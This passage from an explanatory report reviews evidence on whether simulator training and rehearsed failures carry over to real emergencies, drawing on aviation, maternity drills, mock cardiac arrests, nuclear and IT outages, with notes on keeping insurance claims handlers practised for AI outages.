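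Physical fidelity is the easiest kind to see, but the other kinds can matter more. The nuclear crews at Halden worked in the same laboratory control room throughout, but failed far more often when their instruments were misleading. An insurer could build a perfect replica of its claims software but fill it with invented claims that each contain one obvious flaw. Handlers would get better practice at judging claims from a folder of printed documents from old claims, with a page missing and a date that does not match, than this replica would give them, though worse practice at using the software.

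### Hours saved in the real aircraft

One way to measure transfer is to count the hours of real practice that a simulator saves. The transfer effectiveness ratio is:

(hours in the real aircraft without simulator training − hours with it) ÷ hours in the simulator

Suppose student pilots need 10 hours in an aircraft to learn a set of manoeuvres, but only 7 if they first spend 5 hours in a simulator. The ratio of aircraft hours saved to simulator hours is (10 − 7) ÷ 5 = 0.6, so each simulator hour replaces 36 minutes of flying. If the students who used the simulator needed 11 hours in the aircraft, the ratio would be −0.2, which is called negative transfer.

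The ratio usually falls as simulator time increases. Early sessions teach what the simulator teaches well, such as the order of the steps. Later ones repeat it, while the students still have to learn the feel of the aircraft in the air. Continuing the invented example:

| Simulator hours | Aircraft hours still needed | Ratio for all simulator hours | Ratio for the latest five hours |
|---|---|---|---|
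| 5 | 7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 15 | 5.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

If an hour in the simulator costs a quarter as much as an hour in the aircraft, an extra simulator hour pays for itself only if it saves more than a quarter of an hour in the aircraft. Ten simulator hours would still save money overall, but not as much as five hours would. A flying school that looked only at the average of 0.4 aircraft hours saved per simulator hour would miss this.

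The ratio is less useful for recurrent training because it measures how quickly people reach a standard, not how long they maintain it. It also requires a comparison group that learns entirely in the real aircraft, which no airline would allow for engine fire training. A claims office could more easily calculate something similar by comparing how many days of supervised live work handlers need to get back up to standard after a year away, with and without exercises during that year.

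### Student pilots in a real aircraft

An upset is an unexpected position, such as a steep dive or a roll onto the aircraft's back, that threatens the pilot's control. Loss of control caused nearly 40% of deaths in airline accidents worldwide from 1998 to 2007, and many airlines use simulators to teach pilots to recover from upsets. Testing this training in an airliner would be too dangerous, so researchers at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University tested it with student pilots in a small aerobatic aircraft.

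In *An Experiment to Evaluate Transfer of Low-Cost Simulator-Based Upset-Recovery Training*, Rogers, Boquet and colleagues (2009) gave 25 students ten hours of classroom teaching and ten hours on Microsoft Flight Simulator, an ordinary desktop program. Another 26 students had neither. In the air, students closed their eyes while a safety pilot put the aircraft into an upset, upright or upside down, with the nose high or low. They then opened their eyes and tried to return to level flight while losing as little height as possible.

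The trained students did significantly better on 16 of 23 measures. They generally rolled upright sooner, adjusted the throttle sooner and pulled out of dives more firmly. They also lost less height on average in all four upsets, but the difference was statistically significant only in the two that began with the nose low.

Leland, Rogers and colleagues (2009), in *An Experiment to Evaluate Transfer of Upset-Recovery Training*, tested whether a much more elaborate simulator would help. They gave 25 more students the same classroom teaching and five hours on the desktop program, then trained them in a centrifuge, a spinning simulator that presses pilots into their seats as a real aircraft does when it pulls out of a dive.

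Average height lost, in feet:

| Upset | Untrained students | Desktop simulator | Desktop and centrifuge | Best recovery with experienced pilots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nose low, upright | 728 | 565 | 600 | 220 |
| Nose high, upright | 340 | 331 | 213 | gained 50 |
| Nose low, upside down | 1,069 | 949 | 885 | 350 |
| Nose high, upside down | 465 | 382 | 368 | gained 30 |

Centrifuge training had little clear benefit. Students who trained in the centrifuge lost less height than the desktop group in the upright, nose-high upset, but the difference was no longer significant after allowing for the number of comparisons. The test was also uneven, because motion sickness and scheduling problems cut the average centrifuge time from the planned five hours to about two and a half, and some of these students then waited up to four weeks for their test flight. The desktop group flew within two weeks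 of finishing.

The centrifuge group therefore did about as well with seven and a half simulator hours as the desktop group did with ten. Trainees may have learned more per hour in the centrifuge, or the last few desktop hours may have added little because of diminishing returns.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from any simulator. In *The benefits and limitations of ground-based upset-recovery training for general aviation pilots*, Rogers and Boquet (2012) later found that the classroom teaching alone improved students' recoveries from the same four upsets. The desktop group had also started with more flying experience than the untrained students, an average of 201 hours against 161.

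Training made less difference to whether students could recover at all. In the upside-down, nose-low upset, the safety pilot had to take over from 6 of 25 desktop-trained students and 8 of 25 untrained ones. The averages in the table leave out those attempts.

Both trained groups still performed far worse than pilots used to this kind of flying. The trained students lost roughly two and a half times as much height in the nose-low upsets, though the last column of the table exaggerates the gap because it gives the experienced pilots' best recorded recoveries, not their average. Rogers and colleagues observed that pilots who normally fly straight and level are reluctant to move the controls as far as a serious upset requires, and that training reduced this reluctance but did not eliminate it. They concluded that desktop training can prepare pilots for aerobatic flying but cannot replace it.

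Better teaching seems to have mattered more than better equipment. In an earlier round with the same desktop program, trained students lost slightly more height than untrained ones in three of the four upsets. The researchers then changed the lessons, for example by putting more emphasis on large control movements and teaching students to start pulling out of some dives while still rolling upright. The next trained group lost less height than the untrained students in every upset. The researchers had also switched to a different aircraft, so the two rounds are not strictly comparable.

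Other tests in real aircraft have been less encouraging. Rogers and colleagues describe one in which airline pilots with more upset training or aerobatic experience recovered a modified Learjet no better than pilots with less. In another, people who had learned aerobatic maneuvers on desktop simulators later flew the maneuvers no better than people who had not. However, everyone in that experiment had five hours of flight lessons before the test, which may have erased any advantage from the simulators.

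### Does the simulator need to move?

Many airline simulators use expensive machinery to tilt and shift the cabin in imitation of an aircraft's movement. In 2012, researchers who had pooled decades of experiments found "no evidence that simulator motion improves flight performance in real aircraft", according to AVweb's *Simulator Training*. A similar analysis in 2005, based on only seven studies, had found a small advantage for motion of 0.16 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance.

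The 2012 study did find that motion helped with some kinds of training. The movement of the cabin may be a pilot's first sign of an engine failure or a gust, whereas in a turn the pilot has started, it only confirms what the pilot has just done. Motion seemed important for complete beginners learning to handle such disturbances or to control an unstable craft, and it helped helicopter pilots more than aeroplane pilots. Experienced pilots practising ordinary manoeuvres in aeroplanes gained little. The researchers added that even experts may benefit from motion when they practise correcting a disturbance by hand, because automation now does most of their flying.

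Pilots who train with weak or badly delayed simulator motion can perform worse in a real aircraft, where the sensations are different. A simulator has limited room to move, so it has to weaken the sensations of flight, and it adds false ones when it returns the cabin to the centre.

Trainees are poor judges of this kind of accuracy. In a 1976 experiment, researchers randomly reversed the direction in which the simulator banked, and no participant noticed anything unusual, even when questioned afterwards. Staff who say an exercise felt realistic may also be mistaken.

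A designer can choose what to copy by asking what people rely on when they make the real decision. In a claims exercise, the date on a photograph of spoiled food may matter a great deal, while the screen layout may hardly matter unless the exercise is meant to teach the software.

### Familiar emergencies in unfamiliar forms

Training can be unrealistic even in a highly realistic simulator, because pilots know what is about to happen. Steve Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested how much this matters with 18 working 747 pilots. When emergencies took the form the pilots knew from training, all 18 responded correctly to each one, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. When the researchers presented the same emergencies in unfamiliar ways, the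 pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors.

Geven thinks ordinary drills leave out recognising an emergency in its many possible forms. A pilot who knows that an engine is about to fail only has to carry out the response, but on a real flight the pilot must first work out that an engine has failed, perhaps while busy with something else. The unfamiliar versions may also have been harder in other ways, so surprise may not explain all the errors. Still, a perfect score in the familiar drill did not reliably predict how the same pilots would cope with a different version.

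Dutch researchers tested a possible remedy in an experiment published in 2018. Twenty airline pilots practised controlling a simulated aircraft after an engine or rudder failure. The cockpit resembled an airliner's, but the aircraft behaved like a light twin-propeller aeroplane, a type most of the pilots rarely flew. Each pilot completed 14 short exercises, about half an hour of flying in total.

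Ten of the pilots knew what would fail, and repeated each kind of failure several times before moving on to the next. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong. For them, the researchers varied the timing of the failure, the side it affected and the wind, and kept switching between kinds of failure. These pilots generally took longer to identify the faults during practice, so an instructor who judged the two methods by that day's performance might have chosen the wrong one.

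All the pilots then took off from a different airport. The right engine gradually lost more than half its thrust, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised handling uneven thrust, but not the landing that followed. As the aircraft slowed, its remaining controls would become too weak to counter the working engine. A pilot could solve this by landing faster than usual, or by using little power and descending more steeply.

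| Result | Predictable practice | Varied practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Landed elsewhere | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Lost control in the air | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Average throttle setting on slowing to the critical speed | 56% | 19% |

Three of the pilots whose practice had been predictable responded to the loss of control by adding power, which made it worse. The pilots with varied practice did not identify the failures significantly faster, so their advantage probably came from a better understanding of how speed and power affected control.

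That advantage did not clearly extend to an unrelated problem, false readings on the airspeed display. Both groups took around two minutes to identify the fault, with no significant difference between them. The experiment is relevant to the European rule that gives pilots credit for a whole group of malfunctions after they handle one. It suggests that skill can carry over between malfunctions that share an underlying principle, but it provides no evidence of a general ability to cope with surprises.

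The groups were small, and because the test came soon after the practice, the experiment cannot show how long the benefit lasts. But varied practice took no more flying time than predictable practice. A claims office could try varied practice at little expense by withholding the AI's summary in one exercise, inserting a wrong policy match in another and leaving everything working in a third, without telling handlers which to expect.

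### When practice teaches the wrong response

Negative transfer can be disastrous. In November 2001, American Airlines flight 587 flew into the turbulent wake of a larger aircraft shortly after take-off from New York. The first officer repeatedly pushed the rudder pedals hard in one direction and then the other. The forces broke off the tail fin, and 265 people died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the crash to these rudder movements. It identified the design of the Airbus A300-600's rudder system and parts of the airline's upset training as contributing factors.

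In one of the airline's simulator exercises, a simulated wake rolled the aircraft steeply to one side. The software briefly suppressed the effect of the pilot's controls to make sure this happened. The NTSB concluded that the exercise could have given the first officer an exaggerated idea of what a wake does to a large aircraft and led him to use the controls aggressively, which would have a very different effect in real flight.

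A captain who had flown with the first officer years earlier remembered him using the rudder forcefully in wake turbulence and saying that the airline's course had taught him to. This supports the link with training, but other pilots took the same course, and the investigators also thought that this first officer tended to overreact to wakes.

The crash of Colgan Air flight 3407 near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009 is a less clear example. The aircraft slowed too much as it approached the airport, and the control column shook to warn of a stall, in which the wings lose much of their lift. The captain pulled the column back when he should have pushed it forward, and 50 people died. At the time, airlines usually trained pilots on stalls they were expecting, and taught them to recover at the first warning while losing as little height as possible. Trying to keep height could discourage a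 pilot from lowering the nose, which is necessary to end a stall.

But the NTSB found the captain's actions inconsistent with his training and thought they reflected startle and confusion. It also found that the training had not fully prepared the crew for an unexpected stall and had not covered recovery from a fully developed one. This suggests that the exercises failed to help him rather than that they taught him to pull.

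The desktop program at Embry-Riddle could also have taught a wrong response. If the real aerobatic aircraft stalls while pulling out of a slow dive, the pilot only needs to move the stick slightly forward. In the simulator, the pilot had to push it forward until the aircraft was weightless for a second or two. The program was reasonably accurate in fast dives, and the trained students lost significantly less height in the upsets that began with one. They had no significant advantage in the nose-high upsets, where the aircraft flies slowly and close to a stall. Rogers and colleagues suggest that the program's errors may explain the difference, although nose-high recoveries also require control movements less familiar to the students.

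After the Colgan and Air France 447 accidents, regulators began requiring pilots to train in stall recovery. To practise recovering from a full stall, pilots may have to ignore warnings that they should act on immediately in real flight. Some instructors feared that this would teach pilots to react late.

In *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?*, Landman, Mol and colleagues (2023) tested this with 40 airline pilots. Half slowed the simulated aircraft themselves and let the warnings build up before recovering. The other half started from a paused simulation that had already reached the same point, and recovered as soon as it started running. All the pilots then faced an unannounced stall caused by a strong gust.

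The pilots who had flown past the warnings reacted after 2.36 seconds on average, and those who had started from a paused simulation after 2.49 seconds. The difference was not significant. In a separate test of recognising stalls, four of the 20 pilots who had started from a paused simulation mistook the shaking caused by excessive speed for a stall. None of the pilots who had flown past the warnings made that mistake, but they tended to lower the nose less firmly in the surprise stall and felt under more time pressure.

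Landman and colleagues recommend both kinds of practice. One short session with experienced pilots cannot rule out a harmful habit developing over years of recurrent training, but it provided no evidence that flying past the warnings immediately slows pilots' reactions.

A claims exercise could also teach bad habits. If the practice software checked policy limits automatically and the real fallback system did not, handlers could learn to skip that check. If the exercise included far more false claims than handlers see in real work, it might make them too suspicious of honest customers.

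### Most tests take place in simulators

Landman and colleagues trained and tested their pilots in the same simulator, and so did the researchers who compared predictable and varied practice. Researchers call this a quasi-transfer test and use it because real flights are expensive and some emergencies are too dangerous to create in the air. It can show that one method of practice prepares people better than another for a new problem in the simulator, but not that either method would help in an aircraft.

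A quasi-transfer test can also miss an error that the training and the test share. A pilot who learned to use large rudder movements in American's wake exercise might have scored well if the airline had tested him in the same simulator, where the tail fin could not break off.

Simulator tests also lack some of the pressure of a real emergency. Landman and colleagues think their test probably caused less surprise and stress than a real stall would. The experiments at Embry-Riddle took place in a real aircraft, but the students knew that an upset was coming and that a safety pilot could take over. They were also inexperienced pilots in a light aircraft, so their results may not predict how an airline crew would handle an upset in a large jet.

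A claims office could run a much better test, because a second person can check each decision before the office pays a claim. The office could randomly assign half its handlers to a year of exercises, then, without notice, give all the handlers a batch of real claims to process without the AI. The difference in accuracy and speed between the two halves would directly measure how well the exercises carry over to real work on an ordinary day. The test would leave out the added pressure of a storm that brings in thousands of claims.

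## Have rehearsals helped when real failures came?

Most of the failures that people rehearse happen too rarely to show whether rehearsal helps, but hospitals are an exception. A large maternity unit may face the same dangerous complication more than a hundred times a year. Its staff record what happens to each baby, so researchers can compare injury rates before and after a programme of drills.

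### Drills for a trapped shoulder

In shoulder dystocia, the baby's head comes out but a shoulder catches behind the mother's pubic bone. Staff can rarely predict it and have only minutes to free the baby. Pulling too hard on the head can damage the brachial plexus, the nerves that control the arm. Safer methods include pressing above the pubic bone, rotating the shoulders and delivering the rear arm first.

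Southmead Hospital in Bristol, England, has about 6,000 births a year and began training staff for birth emergencies in 2000. Staff from different professions take a one-day course together, which includes 30 minutes of hands-on practice for shoulder dystocia. *Prevention of brachial plexus injury* (2015) compares the four years before the training with two later periods:

| | 1996–99 (before training) | 2001–04 | 2009–12 |
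|---|---|---|---|
| Cases of shoulder dystocia | 324 | 262 | 562 |
| Cases in which staff used a recognised method | 46.3% | 92% | 99.8% |
| Babies with a brachial plexus injury | 24 (7.4%) | 6 (2.3%) | 7 (1.2%) |

In the last period, no baby had an injury that lasted more than 12 months.

An earlier study of Southmead reported that injuries fell from 9.3% to 2.3% of cases. The starting figure is higher because it covers all injuries to the baby at birth, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Shoulder dystocia training improves neonatal outcomes* (2008). The article also notes that the lead researcher had consulted for the company that makes the training mannequin. The fall is too large to attribute to chance. *Ochsner Obstetrics and Gynecology Simulation Program* puts the risk after training at a quarter of the earlier risk, with a margin of error from about a tenth to just over a half.

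Better training could also have artificially lowered the injury rate per recorded case. Staff who have practised for shoulder dystocia may notice and record mild cases that they would once have ignored, and mild cases seldom cause injuries. Based on the birth totals in *Practical obstetric multi-professional training (PROMPT)* (Papageorgiou, Brodowski and colleagues, 2025), recorded cases rose from 2.0% of births before training to 3.3% in the last period. Measuring injuries against all births avoids this problem. Injuries fell from about 1.5 per 1,000 births to 0.5 and then 0.4. The overall reduction is 73%, compared with 83% per recorded case, so most of the improvement remains.

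The Southmead study had no comparison hospital, however, and other things changed over those 16 years. 2 Minute Medicine's *Improved shoulder dystocia management and outcomes after training* notes that caesarean sections became more common and that the researchers relied on what staff wrote in patients' charts.

Other hospitals have reported similar falls. In *Effects of shoulder dystocia training on the incidence of brachial plexus injury*, the injury rate in these births dropped from 30% to 10.67% after training. Mothers' body mass index and babies' weights also fell, which would make births easier, but training was still associated with fewer injuries after the researchers adjusted for such differences. At Papageorgiou and colleagues' hospital in Hannover, Germany, injuries fell from 7 in 48 cases to 1 in 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

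### The same course across Scotland

Southmead's staff had designed the course themselves and believed in it. *THISTLE*, the plan for a trial in Scotland, argued that the course also needed a randomised test outside "enthusiastic early adopter" hospitals.

The trial covered 12 large maternity units, all of which would get the training. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups of four, with start dates six months apart, so they could compare units that had started with units still waiting and allow for changes affecting the whole country. Each unit sent a small team to learn the course and teach it to the rest of the staff.

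*Effect of hands-on interprofessional simulation training for local emergencies in Scotland*, by Lenguerrand, Winter and colleagues, reports results for 87,204 births. Its main measure was the Apgar score, a quick rating of a newborn's condition, five minutes after birth. A score below 7 is a warning sign. The proportion of full-term babies with low scores rose from 1.32% before training to 1.59% afterwards. After adjustment for the trend over time, the odds of a low score were 21% lower with training, but the margin of error ran from 37% lower to 1% higher.

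Some units started early, others started late, and two never ran the course. When the researchers used each unit's actual start date, the benefit disappeared, and the odds of a low Apgar score were 1% higher with training. Random assignment protects that analysis less well, because units that start promptly may differ from those that delay. Lenguerrand and colleagues concluded that the training, as the units delivered it, had no effect on low Apgar scores. Papageorgiou and colleagues list the trial under "worsened outcomes", which is harsher than its results justify.

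Low scores have many causes, so a course could prevent arm injuries without making low scores much rarer. But at Southmead, low scores roughly halved after training, from 0.86% to 0.44% of the babies studied, so the choice of measure cannot fully explain why Scotland did worse.

The way the course was delivered is a more likely reason for the difference between Scotland's result and Southmead's. Some Scottish units left out core parts, and several dropped the practice for shoulder dystocia. The researchers could not measure what share of staff attended, but doubted that units had trained 90% to 95% of them within a year, as earlier successful programmes had. Southmead had also had years to make the course routine. An organisation that buys a drill programme should still expect a result closer to Scotland's than to Southmead's unless nearly everyone takes part.

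A Dutch randomised trial gives some support to the drills themselves. Training halved injuries to babies from shoulder dystocia, although the margin of error ranged from a 75% reduction to almost none. The researchers' model suggested that the benefits diminished after about three months without a refresher.

Papageorgiou and colleagues report that a review of 11 randomised trials, covering hospital emergencies more generally, found that interactive training may make little or no difference to patients' survival. The reviewers had low confidence in that finding, and the trials differed too much to combine into one estimate.

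### Mock cardiac arrests

In a mock code, an instructor announces a cardiac arrest on a working ward, and whoever is available treats a mannequin. Afterwards the team reviews what it did and how long each step took.

Josey, Smith and colleagues studied 26 American hospitals in one healthcare system (*Hospitals with More-active Participation in Conducting Standardized In-situ Mock Codes*, 2018). The drills lasted no more than five minutes, and each hospital chose how many to run. The researchers classed each hospital as more or less active compared with others of similar size. The more active hospitals typically ran 17.6 drills a year per 100 beds, and the less active ones 3.2.

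| Patients who survived a real cardiac arrest | More active hospitals | Less active hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| All 26 hospitals | 42.8% | 31.8% |
| Large hospitals | 35.1% | 28.9% |
| Medium-sized hospitals | 63.7% | 39.8% |
| Small hospitals | 51.3% | 57.6% |

The difference in small hospitals could easily be due to chance. The overall gap stayed the same after the researchers adjusted for how ill each hospital's patients were. It was also specific to cardiac arrests, since deaths from all causes were no lower in the more active hospitals.

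There are good reasons to doubt that the drills caused the whole gap. Hospitals that volunteer for more drills may also have better managers or more nurses. The gap of 24 percentage points in medium-sized hospitals also seems too large for a few short exercises to explain. Staff at the more active hospitals did not perform better CPR in the drills, though they gave a simulated electric shock within two minutes in 35.0% of drills, compared with 25.8% at the less active hospitals. Extra practice that barely improved what staff did with a mannequin seems unlikely to have saved so many patients. Josey and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis to test in a proper trial.

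Earlier evidence came mainly from children's hospitals. Andreatta, Saxton and colleagues (2011), in *Simulation-based mock codes significantly correlate with improved pediatric patient cardiopulmonary arrest survival rates*, describe a hospital that called mock codes (cardiopulmonary arrest drills) at random and made them more frequent over four years. Survival after cardiopulmonary arrest rose to about 50%, and the increase correlated closely with the number of drills. However, anything else that improved steadily over those years would also have correlated with survival.

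A later programme in a children's heart unit provides more direct evidence that practice helps in real emergencies. *Improved Code Team Performance and Outcomes* reports that teams became faster at giving epinephrine, a drug that helps restart the heart, in both drills and real arrests, and that survival improved. Measuring the same action in both settings can show whether people later got better at what they had practised. A claims office could do this by timing how long handlers take to match a claim to the weather record, first in exercises and then during a real outage.

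### Air France 447

Rates like these are not available for most failures, so the remaining evidence comes from individual cases. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and because the captain was resting, two copilots had to fly by hand. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

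Air France's pilots had practised handling a loss of airspeed readings at low altitude. BEA, the French accident investigation agency, found that neither copilot had trained to handle one at high altitude, or to fly the aircraft by hand there. The thin air there makes an aircraft more sensitive to the controls and leaves less room between normal flight and a stall.

One part of their training does seem to have carried over. About 11 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, one copilot announced that they had lost the speeds. But neither copilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, which is to hold a fixed nose angle and engine setting. The pilot at the controls raised the nose instead, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds without the crew recognising the stall.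 The same pilot also selected full power, a sensible response to an approaching stall near the ground, but at that height the engines could produce little extra thrust.

BEA's report also criticised recurrent training in general, because the exercises were too familiar to test how crews reacted to the unexpected. Yet lack of practice cannot fully explain the accident. BEA examined more than a dozen earlier cases in which similar Airbus aircraft lost airspeed readings while cruising. Few of those crews followed the procedure either, but all kept control.

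### The isolation condenser at Fukushima Daiichi

Unit 1 at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had an isolation condenser, which can cool a reactor without pumps. Steam from the reactor passes through pipes in a tank of water, turns back to liquid and flows down into the reactor. The condenser still needs electricity to open or close its valves.

When the earthquake struck on 11 March 2011, the reactor shut down and the condenser started automatically. It cooled the reactor so quickly that the operators closed the valves to stay within the plant's cooling limit of 55°C an hour. They then opened and closed one valve to keep the pressure steady. Up to this point, they followed their ordinary shutdown procedures competently.

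The earthquake had also cut the plant's mains supply, so emergency generators provided power until the tsunami arrived about 50 minutes later. The flood knocked out Unit 1's generators and batteries, and the control panels went dark. The valve was closed then, but the operators could not see its position. The loss of battery power also triggered a safety feature that closes the condenser's valves in case a pipe has burst.

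The Japanese government's investigation committee found that none of the operators on shift had ever run the condenser in a real event. Older colleagues had told them that it made a thunderous noise and gave off a lot of steam. Staff outside saw a little steam and took it as a sign that the condenser was working. Managers in the plant's emergency centre believed this for hours while the reactor boiled dry. In the evening some indicator lights came back, and the operators opened the valves. They soon closed one again when the steam stopped, fearing that the tank was empty, but the emergency centre did not learn that cooling had stopped.

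The plant had trained its staff for accidents in which they could still read their instruments. Practicing without power might have taught operators and managers to treat the condenser as stopped until they had proof it was running. This practice might not have saved the reactor, because some of the valves were inside the sealed containment building, where nobody could reach them. But managers who knew Unit 1 had no cooling would have had reason to bring in water sooner.

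### Facebook and Netflix

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp disappeared from the internet for about six hours. According to the company's account, engineers doing routine maintenance ran a command that accidentally disconnected all its data centres from each other. A bug kept a checking tool from blocking the command. The servers that other computers use to find Facebook on the internet then withdrew themselves, as they were designed to do when they lost contact with a data centre.

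The outage also disabled the tools engineers would normally use to repair it. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where strict security delayed them. The company had never rehearsed losing this whole network.

Facebook had, however, practised restarting in its "storm" drills, which take a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. The data centres' power use had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have overloaded electrical systems and crashed the software again. The company credits the drills with giving its engineers the experience to restore services gradually, with no further widespread failure.

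Netflix had practised something much closer to the failure it later faced. On 20 September 2015, a fault in an Amazon database service disrupted more than 20 other Amazon services in one region, and some large websites had trouble for six to eight hours. Netflix moved its customers to other regions, as it did in its regular Chaos Kong exercises, and so reported only a brief problem.

The exercises could not have helped without spare capacity in a second region. On Christmas Eve in 2012, Netflix depended on a single region for its American service, so when another Amazon fault stopped many customers from watching on their televisions for hours, the company had nowhere to move them. It later built the ability to switch regions, and the exercises exposed weaknesses in that system before the real failure came.

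These accounts come from companies with reputations to protect. Facebook's is more convincing than most because the company said which part of the failure it had not rehearsed.

### Paper records in Irish hospitals

Before dawn on 14 May 2021, criminals encrypted much of the computer network of Ireland's public health service, the HSE. The HSE shut down all its systems to stop the attack from spreading. Hospital staff went back to pen and paper, carried test results by hand and cancelled many appointments. The attackers released a decryption key after six days, but the HSE took until September to recover nearly all its software.

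The HSE commissioned an independent review from the accounting firm PwC, which found that the service had no written instructions for responding to a cyberattack of this kind and no tested plan for losing all its systems at once. Technical staff had to decide what to restore first during the emergency.

Many Irish hospitals still used paper charts for much of their work, so staff already practised part of the clinical fallback every day. The Rotunda, a Dublin maternity hospital that had moved to electronic records, cancelled most outpatient visits except those for women at least 36 weeks pregnant. One hospital's response proves little, but there is a clear risk that staff get less practice with paper records as a hospital replaces more of them.

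Many hospitals also get some practice from planned downtime, when they switch off their records system for a few hours to update it. A few hours on paper tests whether nurses can find the right forms. In a week-long outage, staff also need to find what colleagues wrote days earlier, reorder forms and eventually type everything into the restored system. Even brief outages can go badly. Larsen and colleagues (2018) examined 76 American safety reports linked to the loss of electronic records, and in nearly half of them staff had not followed the downtime procedure or did not have one. Those reports cover only cases in which something went wrong, so they can't show how often the procedures fail.

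### The outages of autumn 2026

Overlapping outages hit ChatGPT, Claude and Grok on the morning of 3 September 2026. Walker (2026) notes in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages at one such service are common, but losing all three together is unusual. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error for part of its trouble, Anthropic reported an infrastructure problem, and SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, reported an outage at its Memphis computing centre. Nobody had confirmed a common cause. Some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours.

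An analyst quoted in Kelly (2026), *‘AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on’*, argued that businesses now depend on these tools to operate. The companies' status reports give error rates and recovery times, but not what customers' staff did during the outages or whether they had practised it. Many may have just waited. An outage of a few hours is a poor test of fallback skill in an office whose work can be delayed that long.

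The Microsoft outage of 12 November lasted longer. Microsoft's online office services failed worldwide for about a day, according to Roda in *When nobody checks the work*. Microsoft initially said that a network upgrade had introduced a fault, which stayed hidden until a later change exposed it. Kerner (2026) reports in *When Microsoft went down, the phone picked up the slack* that some businesses used the telephone to stay in touch with customers and partners. Few people need a drill to make a phone call, but staff do need the right numbers, which their company may have stored only in the system that has failed.

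The next day, the FAA kept all departing flights in the United States on the ground for more than four hours by Roda's account, or about five by that of CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026). The problem began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, according to FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop*. A contractor was replacing equipment at a remote site when a router began flooding the rest of the air traffic network with data. It was the second nationwide ground stop since the attacks of September 2001, according to PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026). Richardson's *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure* (2026) reports that airlines cancelled nearly 20,000 flights.

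The FAA's fallback was to stop work. Controllers get plenty of live practice at this on a smaller scale, because the FAA often holds flights bound for a single airport during storms. It is unclear whether they had ever rehearsed losing the national network. As Roda notes, the FAA's backup communications ran on the same network as the main ones, so the failure threatened both. An outage exercise could have revealed that dependence, much as Google's earthquake exercise revealed that its backup workstations needed the network the exercise had disconnected. But the FAA could not switch off the national network without grounding flights, so it would have to test on a copy or a small part of the system.

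Both November failures began with changes to a network, a routine job in computing. Officials did not blame AI for either failure.

### Do rehearsed failures go better?

The cases seem to show that people handle a failure well if they have rehearsed it, and badly if it differs from what they rehearsed. Facebook provides the clearest comparison, because on the same day it struggled with the part of the outage it had never practised and did well at the part it had. But the two parts were not equally difficult, since getting into a disconnected data centre might have taken hours however much the company had practised.

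Unrehearsed failures also tend to be worse to begin with. Organisations rehearse what they expect, and they are more likely to expect to lose one region than everything. Fukushima's operators faced an earthquake, a tsunami and a dark control room, while Netflix lost part of one supplier's service and had working regions to switch to. The outcomes would probably have differed even if neither had ever held an exercise.

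Hindsight also makes the pattern look stronger. Every real failure differs from its rehearsal in some way. Investigators look for that difference after a disaster and find it, but when things go well, people tend to describe the event as the one they had practised. Netflix's exercises began when engineers decided to treat a region as lost, whereas in 2015 a database faltered and other services then failed. If the switch had gone wrong, that difference would have been an obvious explanation.

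Some unrehearsed responses have succeeded. The tsunami also hit Fukushima Daini, a second nuclear plant about 12 kilometres away. Its staff laid about 9 kilometres of heavy cable by hand to restore cooling, and brought all four reactors under control. They still had one outside power line and most of their instruments, so they knew what to repair. The crews who lost their airspeed readings before Air France 447 also coped, mostly without using the procedure for that failure.

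Successes like theirs attract much less attention than crashes. In aviation and nuclear power, an official investigation usually follows an accident, so published cases overrepresent failures. In software, companies choose which incidents to write about and may prefer those that make their exercises look worthwhile. Neither set of cases shows how often people fail despite rehearsing or cope without it. Nobody knows how the same staff would have done in any single event with a different amount of practice.

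Experiments are better evidence for the pattern because they can hold more of this constant. Boeing 747 pilots responded perfectly to familiar emergencies but struggled with unfamiliar versions, and nuclear crews in Norway failed more often when their instruments gave misleading readings. Those tests took place in simulators, but their results agree with the real cases.

Organisations could collect stronger evidence from real failures by recording in advance what each team has practised, and when. They could then log every incident, including those that staff handled without trouble, and have someone who does not know the outcome judge how closely each one resembled an exercise. Hospitals already come closest to this, because they can count every cardiac arrest and every birth in which the baby's shoulder gets trapped. An insurer could record every interruption to its claims agents, however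 short, noting who took over, whether they had practised, and how many of their decisions a later check reversed.

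## Can people who judge cases be kept in practice with test cases?

People who read scans, decide insurance claims or check code work from files, which their employer can save and show them again. These replayed cases can match the equipment and information of the real task almost exactly. A mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) looks the same on the same screen three years later, and a stored claim contains the same policy, photographs and weather record. Hospitals, airlines and power plants, by contrast, have to imitate an emergency before anyone can practise for it.

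The harder problem is knowing the right answer to each test case. A simulator instructor knows which engine has failed because the instructor switched it off. Breast screening also has unusually reliable answers, because a biopsy can confirm a cancer and a clear mammogram three years later is good evidence that the earlier one was normal. Insurers have less reliable answers, since they may never learn that a claim they paid was false. A practice set of detected frauds would train claims handlers on the kinds they already catch. Code is somewhere in between. Engineers can trace a failure to a particular change, but a change that has caused no trouble may still contain a flaw.

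The mix of cases also shifts over time, so a good set of past claims can become a poor guide to next year's.

### Sixty mammograms at a time

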